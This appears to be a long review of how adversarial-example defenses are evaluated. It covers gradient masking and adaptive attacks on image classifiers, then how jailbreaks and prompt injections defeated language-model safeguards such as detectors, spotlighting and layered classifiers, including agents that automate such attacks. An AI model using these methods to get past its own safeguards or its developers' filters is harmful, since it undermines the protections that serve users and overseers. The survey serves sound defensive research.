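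| Attack, adding one change at a time | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With a margin loss and more steps and draws | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These robust accuracies come from 100 images per dataset, and their standard deviations over ten runs are about two to four points, far smaller than the drop. Gradients that produce recognizable pictures are therefore poor evidence of robustness.

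The first version of the re-evaluation had its own error, which Fort found. The attack ran in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous result instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the bound. The corrected study recommends saving the altered images and checking them with a separate program, which would catch attacks that look too strong as well as those that look too weak.

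### Vanishing gradients in ballot readers

Gradient masking can occur in networks that have no defense. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and some networks became so confident that their computed gradients were exactly zero. A ResNet-20 trained only on blank and fully filled bubbles had zero gradients at the start of the attack for all 1,000 bubbles tested.

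Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem by hand for one image, to which a ResNet-20 gave raw scores of 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank". The softmax probability of "blank" should be

$$\frac{e^{-48.582}}{e^{49.218}+e^{-48.582}} \approx 3 \times 10^{-43}$$

This is below about $10^{-38}$, where 32-bit numbers start to lose precision, and the computer rounded it to zero. The probabilities became exactly (1, 0), the same as the correct answer. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the scores is the difference between these probabilities and the correct answer, so it was (0, 0), and the gradient at every earlier layer was zero too. A similar image with scores of 18.516 and −18.059 had a tiny but usable gradient.

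To fix this, they adapted a loss from AutoAttack called the difference of logits ratio:

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the correct label's score, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. A ballot reader has only two labels, so it has no third-highest score. Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, a margin loss like the one in the Carlini-Wagner attack.

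The table gives robust accuracy under a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Network | Bound | Cross-entropy loss | Modified loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | 255/255 | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | 64/255 | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, with ambiguous marks | 255/255 | 45.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | 4/255 | 16.8% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, with ambiguous marks | 16/255 | 64.7% | 0% |

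A bound of 255/255 lets the attacker turn any image into any other, so the first row is a clear example of the third warning sign. The other rows show the fifth, because accuracy rises as the bound grows. The checklist revealed the gradient masking in this case, and the remedy was the same as for defensive distillation.

Masking can also occur in classifiers without a defense. Biggio and colleagues described attacks stalling on ordinary neural networks in 2013, and *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) examined masking in networks trained to protect the privacy of their data. Mahmood and colleagues, whose work came after both, believed they were the first to observe masking in undefended classifiers. Some researchers now check other kinds of models for masking. In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues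 ran SPSA on classifiers that compare each input with the training examples.

The problem has also appeared in privacy research. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) examines defenses against attacks that reconstruct a model's training data. Some of these defenses change the gradients that the attacks need, but researchers had kept testing them with fixed attacks and settings, which overstated how well they protected privacy. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, found no single procedure for detecting masking across deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

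### How certified bounds differ

These tests can expose a bad attack, but none can prove that a better one doesn't exist. A certificate can prove this by bounding the effect of every permitted change at once. The toy classifier gives the seven a score of 0.5, and changes of up to 0.05 per pixel can lower that score by at most 784 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.392, so the label cannot flip. The proof would hold even if the classifier's final step destroyed the gradient, because it doesn't rely on a search.

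The exact worst case is too hard to compute for a large network. Certification methods instead solve an easier problem whose answer is at least as bad as the true worst case. Another approach, randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image, perhaps 1,000, and derives a guarantee from the vote that holds with high probability. For a given threat model, leaving aside that small chance of error,

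$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

If a network has 40% certified accuracy and 55% accuracy under attack, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%. A tighter proof can raise the certified figure. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defenses had not yet matched the robustness measured for adversarial training.

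A score that only estimates a lower bound gives no such guarantee. CLEVER, for example, samples gradients around an image to estimate the smallest change that would fool the network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* showed that CLEVER fails on a staircase-shaped function, which is flat at almost every point but drops at each step. The sampled gradients are zero, so CLEVER rates the network as safe even when a small change would fool it.

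## How adaptive attacks became the expected standard

Tests for gradient masking can show that an attack is weak, but researchers still have to design a strong one. Athalye and colleagues described what such an attack requires in their 2018 study of nine defenses, and by 2020 the evaluation of almost every new defense included an attempt at one. Many of those attempts were inadequate, which led to a dispute over whether a standard set of attacks would be more reliable than a new attack for each defense.

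### What counts as an adaptive attack

Under the 2018 definition, the attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defender has completely specified the defense, using knowledge of that defense and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defense, the attacker has to reconsider the attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which loses its value once a developer adjusts the model to score well on it.

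*Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) uses a toy cipher to show why attacks should be designed after the defense they test. The cipher moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the attacker reads messages by moving the letters back. The defender then switches to 14 places. This defeats the existing attack but adds no security, because the attacker only has to change one number. A defense that stops every published attack may likewise add no security.

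The threat model may limit what the attacker knows and how much he can change an image, but not which attack method he uses. Carlini points out that no reasonable threat model allows an attacker 10 or 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

### Counting the worst result for each image

An evaluator who runs several attacks has to combine their results. Suppose he runs two attacks on four images, and the classifier labels the altered images as follows:

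| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
| Attack B | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Worst result for each image | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0% |

Each attack leaves the classifier with 50% accuracy. But an attacker can try both on every image and keep whichever works, so the robust accuracy is 0%. Let $c(a,x)$ be 1 if the classifier is right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images,

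$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{a}\, c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_{a}\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} c(a,x)$$

A defense can be evaluated against the most effective attack for each image or against the single attack that does best overall. Carlini and colleagues recommend the per-image method in their 2019 guide, although they note that the two results are often close in practice.

Averaging over attacks is worse than either. Adding a third attack that always failed would raise the average accuracy in the example from 50% to 67%, so a defender could improve his score by adding useless attacks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists averaging among the faults of an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC.

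### How the expectation spread

Some researchers had tested defenses with adaptive attacks before the term was defined. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks for each of ten detectors. That year, Warren He and colleagues found that combining several weak defenses did not produce a strong one against an informed attacker.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the share of defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The first two figures come from the defenses in two attack studies, not from a survey of the field, so they show only a rough trend.

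In May 2018, Carlini posted recommendations based on a conference talk, arguing that researchers no longer learned anything from testing defenses against existing attacks. By then, more than 200 papers had proposed defenses, and well over half of those defenses already stopped attackers who used only existing methods. He also objected to the common practice of comparing a new defense's accuracy under fixed attacks, say 90%, with an older defense's accuracy under adaptive attacks, say 10%.

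The 2019 guide replaced that post. Some of its authors had invented defenses that others broke, including Nicolas Papernot (defensive distillation) and Ian Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin (adversarial logit pairing). The guide calls the adaptive evaluation the most important section of any defense paper and tells inventors to try as hard as they can to break their own defense. It also offers its checklist to reviewers but warns them not to apply it mechanically, because some useless defenses would satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, does not satisfy them all.

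The guide also tried to end the use of the oblivious attacker, which Carlini and Wagner had meant only as a very weak test. It says they regret not making this clear and do not want researchers to cite their paper to justify testing against such an attacker.

Three developments probably helped the use of adaptive attacks spread. First, repeated breaks made it likely that someone would attack a new defense soon after publication. Second, released code made such attacks much easier. Athalye and colleagues had spent five times longer rebuilding the 2018 defenses than testing their security. Code was available for three of the ten detectors in 2017 and, at first, for four of the nine defenses in 2018, but Tramèr and colleagues could obtain it for all 13 of the defenses they studied. Third, adversarial training survived adaptive attacks. If every defense had failed, inventors could have dismissed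 these attacks as a test that nothing could pass. The three developments overlapped, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

Researchers now apply the same standard outside image classification, though unevenly. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims about language models. But *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that developers still use a fixed list of hand-written attacks to test most defenses against malicious instructions hidden in an AI agent's data.

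### Thirteen more broken defenses

Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defenses from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, to illustrate a variety of ideas. They circumvented all 13, and most added no robustness. They contacted every team of inventors beforehand. One team did not reply, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked.

According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost all 13 papers included an adaptive test. This seems generous, since their own case studies describe three papers without an explicit one. Reviewers at leading conferences evidently did not require such a test for acceptance. A common mistake in the other papers was to reuse an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one.

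### A detector that measured the effect of noise

Kevin Roth and colleagues had proposed a detector in *The Odds are Odd* (2019) that relied on adversarial images being more sensitive to random noise than ordinary ones. Let $m_i(x)$ be the lead of the predicted label's raw score over that of another label $i$. The detector adds noise $\delta$ to the image many times and computes

$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[m_i(x+\delta)\right]$$

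which is the amount by which noise reduces the lead, on average. It rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any label $i$. The following invented figures, with a threshold of 3, show why the usual attacks fail:

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 30 | 10 |
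| PGD with EOT | 40 | 35 | 5 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so its images barely cross the decision boundary, and noise pushes them back. PGD keeps raising the loss, which makes the classifier far more confident than it is about ordinary images. Roth and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack that combined PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over the noise. This made the wrong label more stable but left the classifier too confident, so the detector still caught most of the images.

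Tramèr and colleagues gave the attack a different goal. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for a permitted change that would make the classifier produce the same raw scores:

$$\min_{x'} \; \left\|z(x') - z(x_t)\right\|^2$$

If an image's class scores look ordinary, so does the top class's lead over the others. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with a bound of 8/255. The new attack fooled the classifier every time. With one kind of noise, the detector caught only 17% of the images, and with ten it caught 10%. EOT had helped little in the original test because it averaged the wrong loss. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the new attack's loss over the noise, the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false-alarm rate on ordinary images.

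### A classifier with a target point for each label

Another of the 13 defenses, by Tianyu Pang and colleagues, changed how the network learns. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, $g(x)$, and the classifier chooses the label $i$ whose fixed target point $\mu_i$ is nearest to $g(x)$. Pang and colleagues had attacked their defense in the standard way, by treating the negative distances as raw scores and raising the cross-entropy loss.

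Tramèr and colleagues looked at those scores and found that the highest was usually near 0 and the others near −200. Defensive distillation had produced similar gaps, so they tried the remedy that worked there and divided the scores by a constant. Accuracy under attack fell only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped cross-entropy and moved the image's features straight toward a wrong target point, trying every wrong label in turn:

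$$\min_{x'} \; \left\|g(x') - \mu_i\right\|^2$$

This reduced accuracy to below 0.5% at a bound of 0.031. The original paper contains much theory, but the attackers needed only the network's rule for picking a label.

### Choosing a simple loss

Both attacks are simpler than the defenses they broke. Each is ordinary gradient descent on a loss that measures what the attacker needs. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent against the noise detector, because raising it too far makes the image easier to detect, so a better optimizer would only make that attack worse. With gradient masking, by contrast, the loss may be the right one but the algorithm cannot increase it.

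An attack can succeed without a consistent loss. EMPIR, one of the defenses, takes a majority vote of three networks. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities, which they knew was not a consistent loss, and still reduced its accuracy to 1.5%.

Sometimes the original attack only needed to be run more thoroughly. Another defense, which trained several networks to give diverse predictions, had a reported accuracy of 48% at a bound of 0.01 against attacks of only ten steps. Tripling the step size reduced accuracy to 26%, running 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves toward the original, eventually reduced it to zero. A third defense that combined networks fell from a reported 57% to under 5%, so all three combinations supported the 2017 finding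 by He and colleagues.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques to break the 13 defenses. They concluded that evaluators already had the right tools but were not choosing among them carefully. No single attack would have broken all 13 defenses, which they took as evidence that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, drew a different lesson from similar failures. They found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guide could get their evaluations wrong, and blamed the lack of a test that works without tuning for each defense. Their answer was AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in order:

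1. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss
2. Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio, a loss that does not change if the defense multiplies all its scores by a constant
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs

Auto-PGD begins with a step size of twice the distortion bound. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then resumes from the best point it has found. AutoAttack runs each of its four attacks only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on, so it automatically reports the worst result for each image.

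Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 classifiers. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defense, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench made the results comparable by ranking defenses on their accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same attacks and distortion bound for every entry on a given dataset. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind. To keep the ranking reliable, Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices, or run an optimization loop on each input. These three categories correspond closely to the three types of obfuscated gradient from 2018. A fixed set of attacks thus works best on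 defenses that don't interfere with it, and the benchmark excludes many of the defenses that most need a tailored attack.

AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even an eligible defense. One network in the ranking used k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is useless. The network's inventors had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack from 30 random starts reduced it to 7.4%. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another version of the same defense, with a claimed robust accuracy of 50%. They reduced its accuracy to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at every step.

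This case led Croce and colleagues to add a warning to AutoAttack. It appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level that the gradient attacks reached. The warning automates the check that white-box attacks beat black-box ones, as they should. RobustBench also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, and lists the AutoAttack figure alongside the lowest accuracy anyone has found.

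Publishing both figures is a sensible compromise because the two tests have different weaknesses. Researchers can tune a defense, perhaps without meaning to, until it resists a fixed set of attacks. The result of a tailored attack depends on the attacker's skill and effort, so a high score may only mean that the attack was weak. An earlier website, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to submit attacks and received too few to stay up to date. The fixed test is therefore more useful for comparing variants of adversarial training, which held the top places in RobustBench in 2021, and the tailored test is more useful for judging a new kind of defense.

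### Attempts to automate adaptive attacks

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, tried to combine the two approaches. They noticed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same parts, and wrote a program that searches for a good combination. The program first tries to make the network easier to attack by removing layers or applying backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It then chooses an attack algorithm, its settings and a loss. To save time, it tries many candidates on a few images, keeps the best quarter, doubles the number of images and repeats. Once it has found a good attack, it searches for another that works on the images where the first failed.

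Yao and colleagues tested their program on 24 defenses. For ten of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and for the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. So a program can do much of the work that Tramèr and colleagues said could not be automated, if an expert has already supplied the right parts. Yao and colleagues agreed that their program still could not find a truly new attack.

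AI agents can in principle read a defense's code and write an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They identified 211 suitable papers with public code, but after a few hours' work on each, they could run the code from only 46. An agent succeeded if it reduced a defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

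They divided the attack into four steps and recorded how many of the 51 published defenses the best agent, based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed at each:

| Step | Defenses completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a multi-step attack | 11 |

The agent failed in many cases before it reached the attack, because it struggled with complicated or outdated code. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps along the gradient but never worked out why they didn't help. It sometimes produced a gradient that was nonzero but useless, in one case by returning the sum of the pixels.

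Newer models did better within months. In the version that Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented at ICML in July, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the simplified ones. These figures probably understate what current agents can do, because coding agents have improved quickly since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents designed attacks on language-model safeguards that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, mostly by recombining and tuning those methods. The paper argues that every defense should at least be tested against this kind of automated search. Like the earlier search program, the agents did much worse without a library of human-designed attacks to build on.

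### Whether a defender can ever show enough

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because a defense is effective only if no attack can bypass it, and no list of failed attacks proves that. They accept that a critic can always ask for one more attack, even after an inventor has tested a hundred. An inventor could object that this makes the standard impossible to meet.

They answer that the inventor must seriously try to break the defense, and that some checks can show whether his attacks are working properly. Doubling the number of attack steps should no longer help. Gradient-free attacks should rarely succeed on images where gradient attacks fail, and an attack on a randomized defense should succeed when the random choices are held fixed. A precise threat model then lets other researchers try to refute the claim. Cryptographers similarly trust most ciphers because years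 of attempts to break them have failed.

Adversarial training shows that a defense can meet such a standard. Many researchers had tried to lower the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and by 2021 their results had converged, with only 0.03 percentage points of accuracy separating the two most effective attacks. A mathematical proof of robustness would be better where feasible, but Carlini and colleagues point out that such proofs usually cover only the images tested, not new ones.

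The objection is stronger as a complaint about who tests defenses. Inventors have good reason to stop testing early, and independent checks are rare. In 2019 there was about one paper re-examining published defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Researchers also get little credit for breaking a single defense, so they tend to publish when they can break eight or more at once. Many defenses have therefore been attacked only by their inventors, and the absence of a published break is weak evidence that they work. Automation could help most with independent testing, since running an agent against one defense cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in early 2025.

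## Whether the distinctions hold for language-model defenses

Chatbots built on language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against that user. Developers try to stop both with extra instructions, further training and filters.

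The three levels of attacker knowledge also apply to language-model defenses, since an attacker may or may not know that a filter is in place. The distortion bound and the tests for gradient masking apply less well.

### Fixed prompt sets as oblivious tests

Researchers often test a defense by running a published collection of malicious prompts with and without it. Those prompts were written to attack other systems, often before the defense existed, so the test simulates an oblivious attacker who makes only one attempt. The prompts may also fail even without the defense, which leaves it nothing to stop. *AutoDojo* reports that the fixed attack in its tests succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defense.

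Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, compared this kind of test with one that uses a more persistent attacker. They used 300 harmful requests and two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the fixed test, each defense faced one prepared prompt per request. In the other test, a second language model wrote its own prompts and had up to ten tries. The strongest defense adds safety instructions to every request and has the model review its answer before releasing it. Against this defense, attacks on Qwen succeeded 9.7% of the time in the fixed test and 45.0% with up to ten tries. On Llama, the rates were 4.0% and 11.7%.

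Two simpler defenses on Llama also performed similarly on the fixed test but differently against the persistent attacker. Spotlighting marks off the user's message as data, and the other defense reminds the model of its safety obligations. Fixed prompts beat spotlighting 7.0% of the time and the reminder 8.0% of the time, while the persistent attacker beat them 31.3% and 16.3% of the time.

Attackers on image classifiers usually combined knowledge of the defense, feedback from it and repeated attempts. Bayoumi and colleagues separated the last two on 100 of the requests to Qwen:

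| Attacker | Successes, no defense | Successes, layered defense |
|---|---|---|
| One prepared prompt | 33 | 11 |
| Ten tries, without seeing the replies | 70 | 41 |
| Ten tries, reading the replies | 72 | 48 |

Most of the rise in successes came from repeated attempts. An attacker who sees no replies is still oblivious in Carlini and Wagner's terms, so a fixed prompt set underestimates even an oblivious attacker. The attacker that read the replies succeeded more often, but the difference could be due to chance. That attacker was itself a small model, and a more capable one might learn more from the replies.

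### Why gradients are a poor guide to text

An attacker can change a pixel slightly, but he can't change a word slightly. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token $a$ as a list of numbers $e_a$. The attacker can compute the gradient $g$ of his loss with respect to those numbers, but he can only replace one token with another. To choose a replacement $b$, he estimates

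$$L(b) - L(a) \approx g \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

This estimate is accurate for small changes, but replacing a token is usually a large change. Suppose each token is a single number $u$, the loss is $3 - u + 2u^2$, and the attacker wants to lower it. The current token is at 0, where the loss is 3 and the slope is −1. The gradient therefore predicts a loss of 2 for a token at 1, but the actual loss is 4. A step to 0.1 would lower the loss to 2.92, but there is no token at 0.1. The estimate at 1 is wrong even though the gradient at 0 is correct and unmasked.

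Experiments without any defense show the same problem. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, searched for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. Among replacements drawn from the gradient's top 1,024, a replacement's rank barely predicted whether it would help, although the top ranks occasionally gave very large gains. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) found that a common text attack lowered its loss almost equally fast with and without gradient guidance.

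Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, measured how often such attacks fail when a solution exists. They used brute force to find short strings that made GPT-2 produce a very unlikely next token, so every test had a known solution. Two existing attacks solved 11.1% and 3.1% of the tests, and 30.6% and 9.5% when they could change ten times as many tokens. The paper also tested four chatbots that accept pictures as well as text. Attacks through the pictures, where gradients work well, succeeded every time on all four.

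The researchers conjectured that better text attacks would succeed too. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) reported a text attack that succeeded with only small changes to earlier methods.

These results make the warning signs for gradient masking less reliable. Gradient attacks normally work on image classifiers, so an evaluator has reason to suspect masking when one fails. On language models, they often fail even without a defense, so a black-box attack that beats a white-box one no longer suggests masking. The signs that depend on a distortion bound have no direct equivalent for language models, because researchers usually let the attacker submit any text.

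### Twelve defenses under stronger attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defenses against four kinds of attacker.

- The gradient attack adjusted tokens as described above. The team used it on only one defense.
- The reinforcement-learning attack trained a language model to write better attacks. This model received the section of each paper that explained how the defense worked.
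- The search attack had a language model revise its most promising attempts, with up to 800 queries per task.
- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table shows the success rates that Nasr and colleagues themselves measured for a fixed attack and the search attack. Both attacks were prompt injections against Gemini 2.5 Pro while it used tools such as email.

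| Defense | How it works | Fixed attack | Search attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | Detector | 26% | 94% |
| Protect AI | Detector | 15% | 90% |
| Model Armor | Detector | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 0% | 71% |
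| MELON | Runs the model again on a different request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Another defense, MetaSecAlign, trains the model to resist injections. Attacks succeeded 2% of the time in its original evaluation, but the search attack succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized safety prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two defenses based on training. The same attack also evaded Data Sentinel, a detector that checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret task, and made the protected model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

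The results were less one-sided on GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never succeeded on it, with or without a defense. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defense, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, so these two defenses gave some protection. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would overcome this protection but did not test this. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

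The human attackers did not know that a defense might be in place, but they could see how the system responded and try again. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. The comparison favors people because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

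These people adapted to the defenses without knowing about them, so "oblivious" does not fully describe an attacker who can query the defended system. Knowing the defense still helps. On one model, the search attack beat MELON 76% of the time without information about it and 95% with full knowledge.

### Defining and measuring success

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that language models have made the problems of attack and defense harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a change within the allowed limit produces the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer is harmful, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Some apparent successes also mean little, such as when a model repeats harmful text the user supplied.

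Researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. According to Rando and colleagues, many tests judged this way count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defense can also score almost perfectly by filtering answers with a model similar to the judge, because the judge then misses the same harmful answers as the filter. Attacks can exploit the scoring too, and Nasr and colleagues found that one of theirs raised its score through repetition alone, so they checked all successful attacks by hand.

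Prompt injections are easier to score, since an evaluator can check whether the model sent the email that the attacker wanted.

A test must also measure how much the defense hinders ordinary users, because a model could block every attack by refusing every request. When Bayoumi and colleagues tested their layered defense on harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, wrongful refusals rose from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

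Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard to define what a model must never say, because a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. This is their reply to the view that preventing jailbreaks should be easier than classifying images correctly because a model only has to avoid certain content in every context.

### Later tests and defenses that held

Several 2026 studies also found that testing with fixed attacks overstates security. *PIArena* reports that an attack that responded to the defense did much better than fixed templates against nearly every defense tested. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* found that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked strong under fixed attacks. However, the rates for fixed attacks came from 420 cases and the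 rates for adaptive attacks from 40 cases selected as vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of the difference.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter written in ordinary program code leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is probably better at protecting secrets than at preventing jailbreaks, because a program can look for a known secret but can't list every harmful answer.

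Other designs restrict what the system can do. CaMeL plans its actions from the user's request before it reads untrusted text, so hidden instructions cannot change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left such designs out of their study because their attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios, and they add that these designs suit only some tasks. *AutoDojo* notes that rewording an injection cannot defeat CaMeL if its security policy is correct.

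*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a system with a proof that injected text cannot authorize an action. No attacker got injected text to authorize one, even with full inside information. The proof serves the same purpose as a certificate for an image classifier and covers only the system's actions. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), it is unknown whether programs that check an agent's actions against fixed rules can, in general, withstand strong attacks designed for them.

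### Layered systems as the unit of testing

Developers rarely rely on one defense. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues note in *STACK* that Anthropic and OpenAI protect their leading models with several safeguards in sequence, but that the security of such systems is unclear. A developer can therefore object that breaking one component with full knowledge and unlimited queries is little evidence about a product whose developer also limits queries, blocks attacks as they appear and pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

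The objection is partly about which question a test should answer:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | Resistance to known attacks by someone who does not adapt |
| Repeated attempts without inside knowledge | Resistance to a persistent outsider |
| Tailored attack with full knowledge | Whether the defense still works once its design is known |
| Paid outsiders attacking the whole system | The effort that particular people need to find a weakness in it |

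Paid testing has become substantial. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored a public contest, run by the company Gray Swan, with $171,800 in prizes.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) paid outsiders to test a layered system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. The system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. Outsiders could earn up to $35,000 for an attack that worked on eight test questions. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that drew out answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. No attack did this for all eight.

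This is good evidence that attacks were hard to find, but weaker evidence that the new system is better than its predecessor. In 695,000 attempts on the predecessor, testers found 13 serious weaknesses. At that rate, testers would find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also report that experts outside the paid program fully broke an intermediate version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

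Testing the whole system can reveal weaknesses that testing its parts would miss. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around the classifiers could let attacks through. Some attacks that evaded the older system also made the model less capable. Two of them reduced its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. This loss of accuracy is comparable to the extra distortion that attackers had to add to evade some image detectors.

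Adding defense layers helps most when the layers fail for different reasons. In the fixed test on Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues found that adding a second set of instructions to spotlighting lowered the attack success rate only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Having the model review its answers then lowered the rate to 9.7%.

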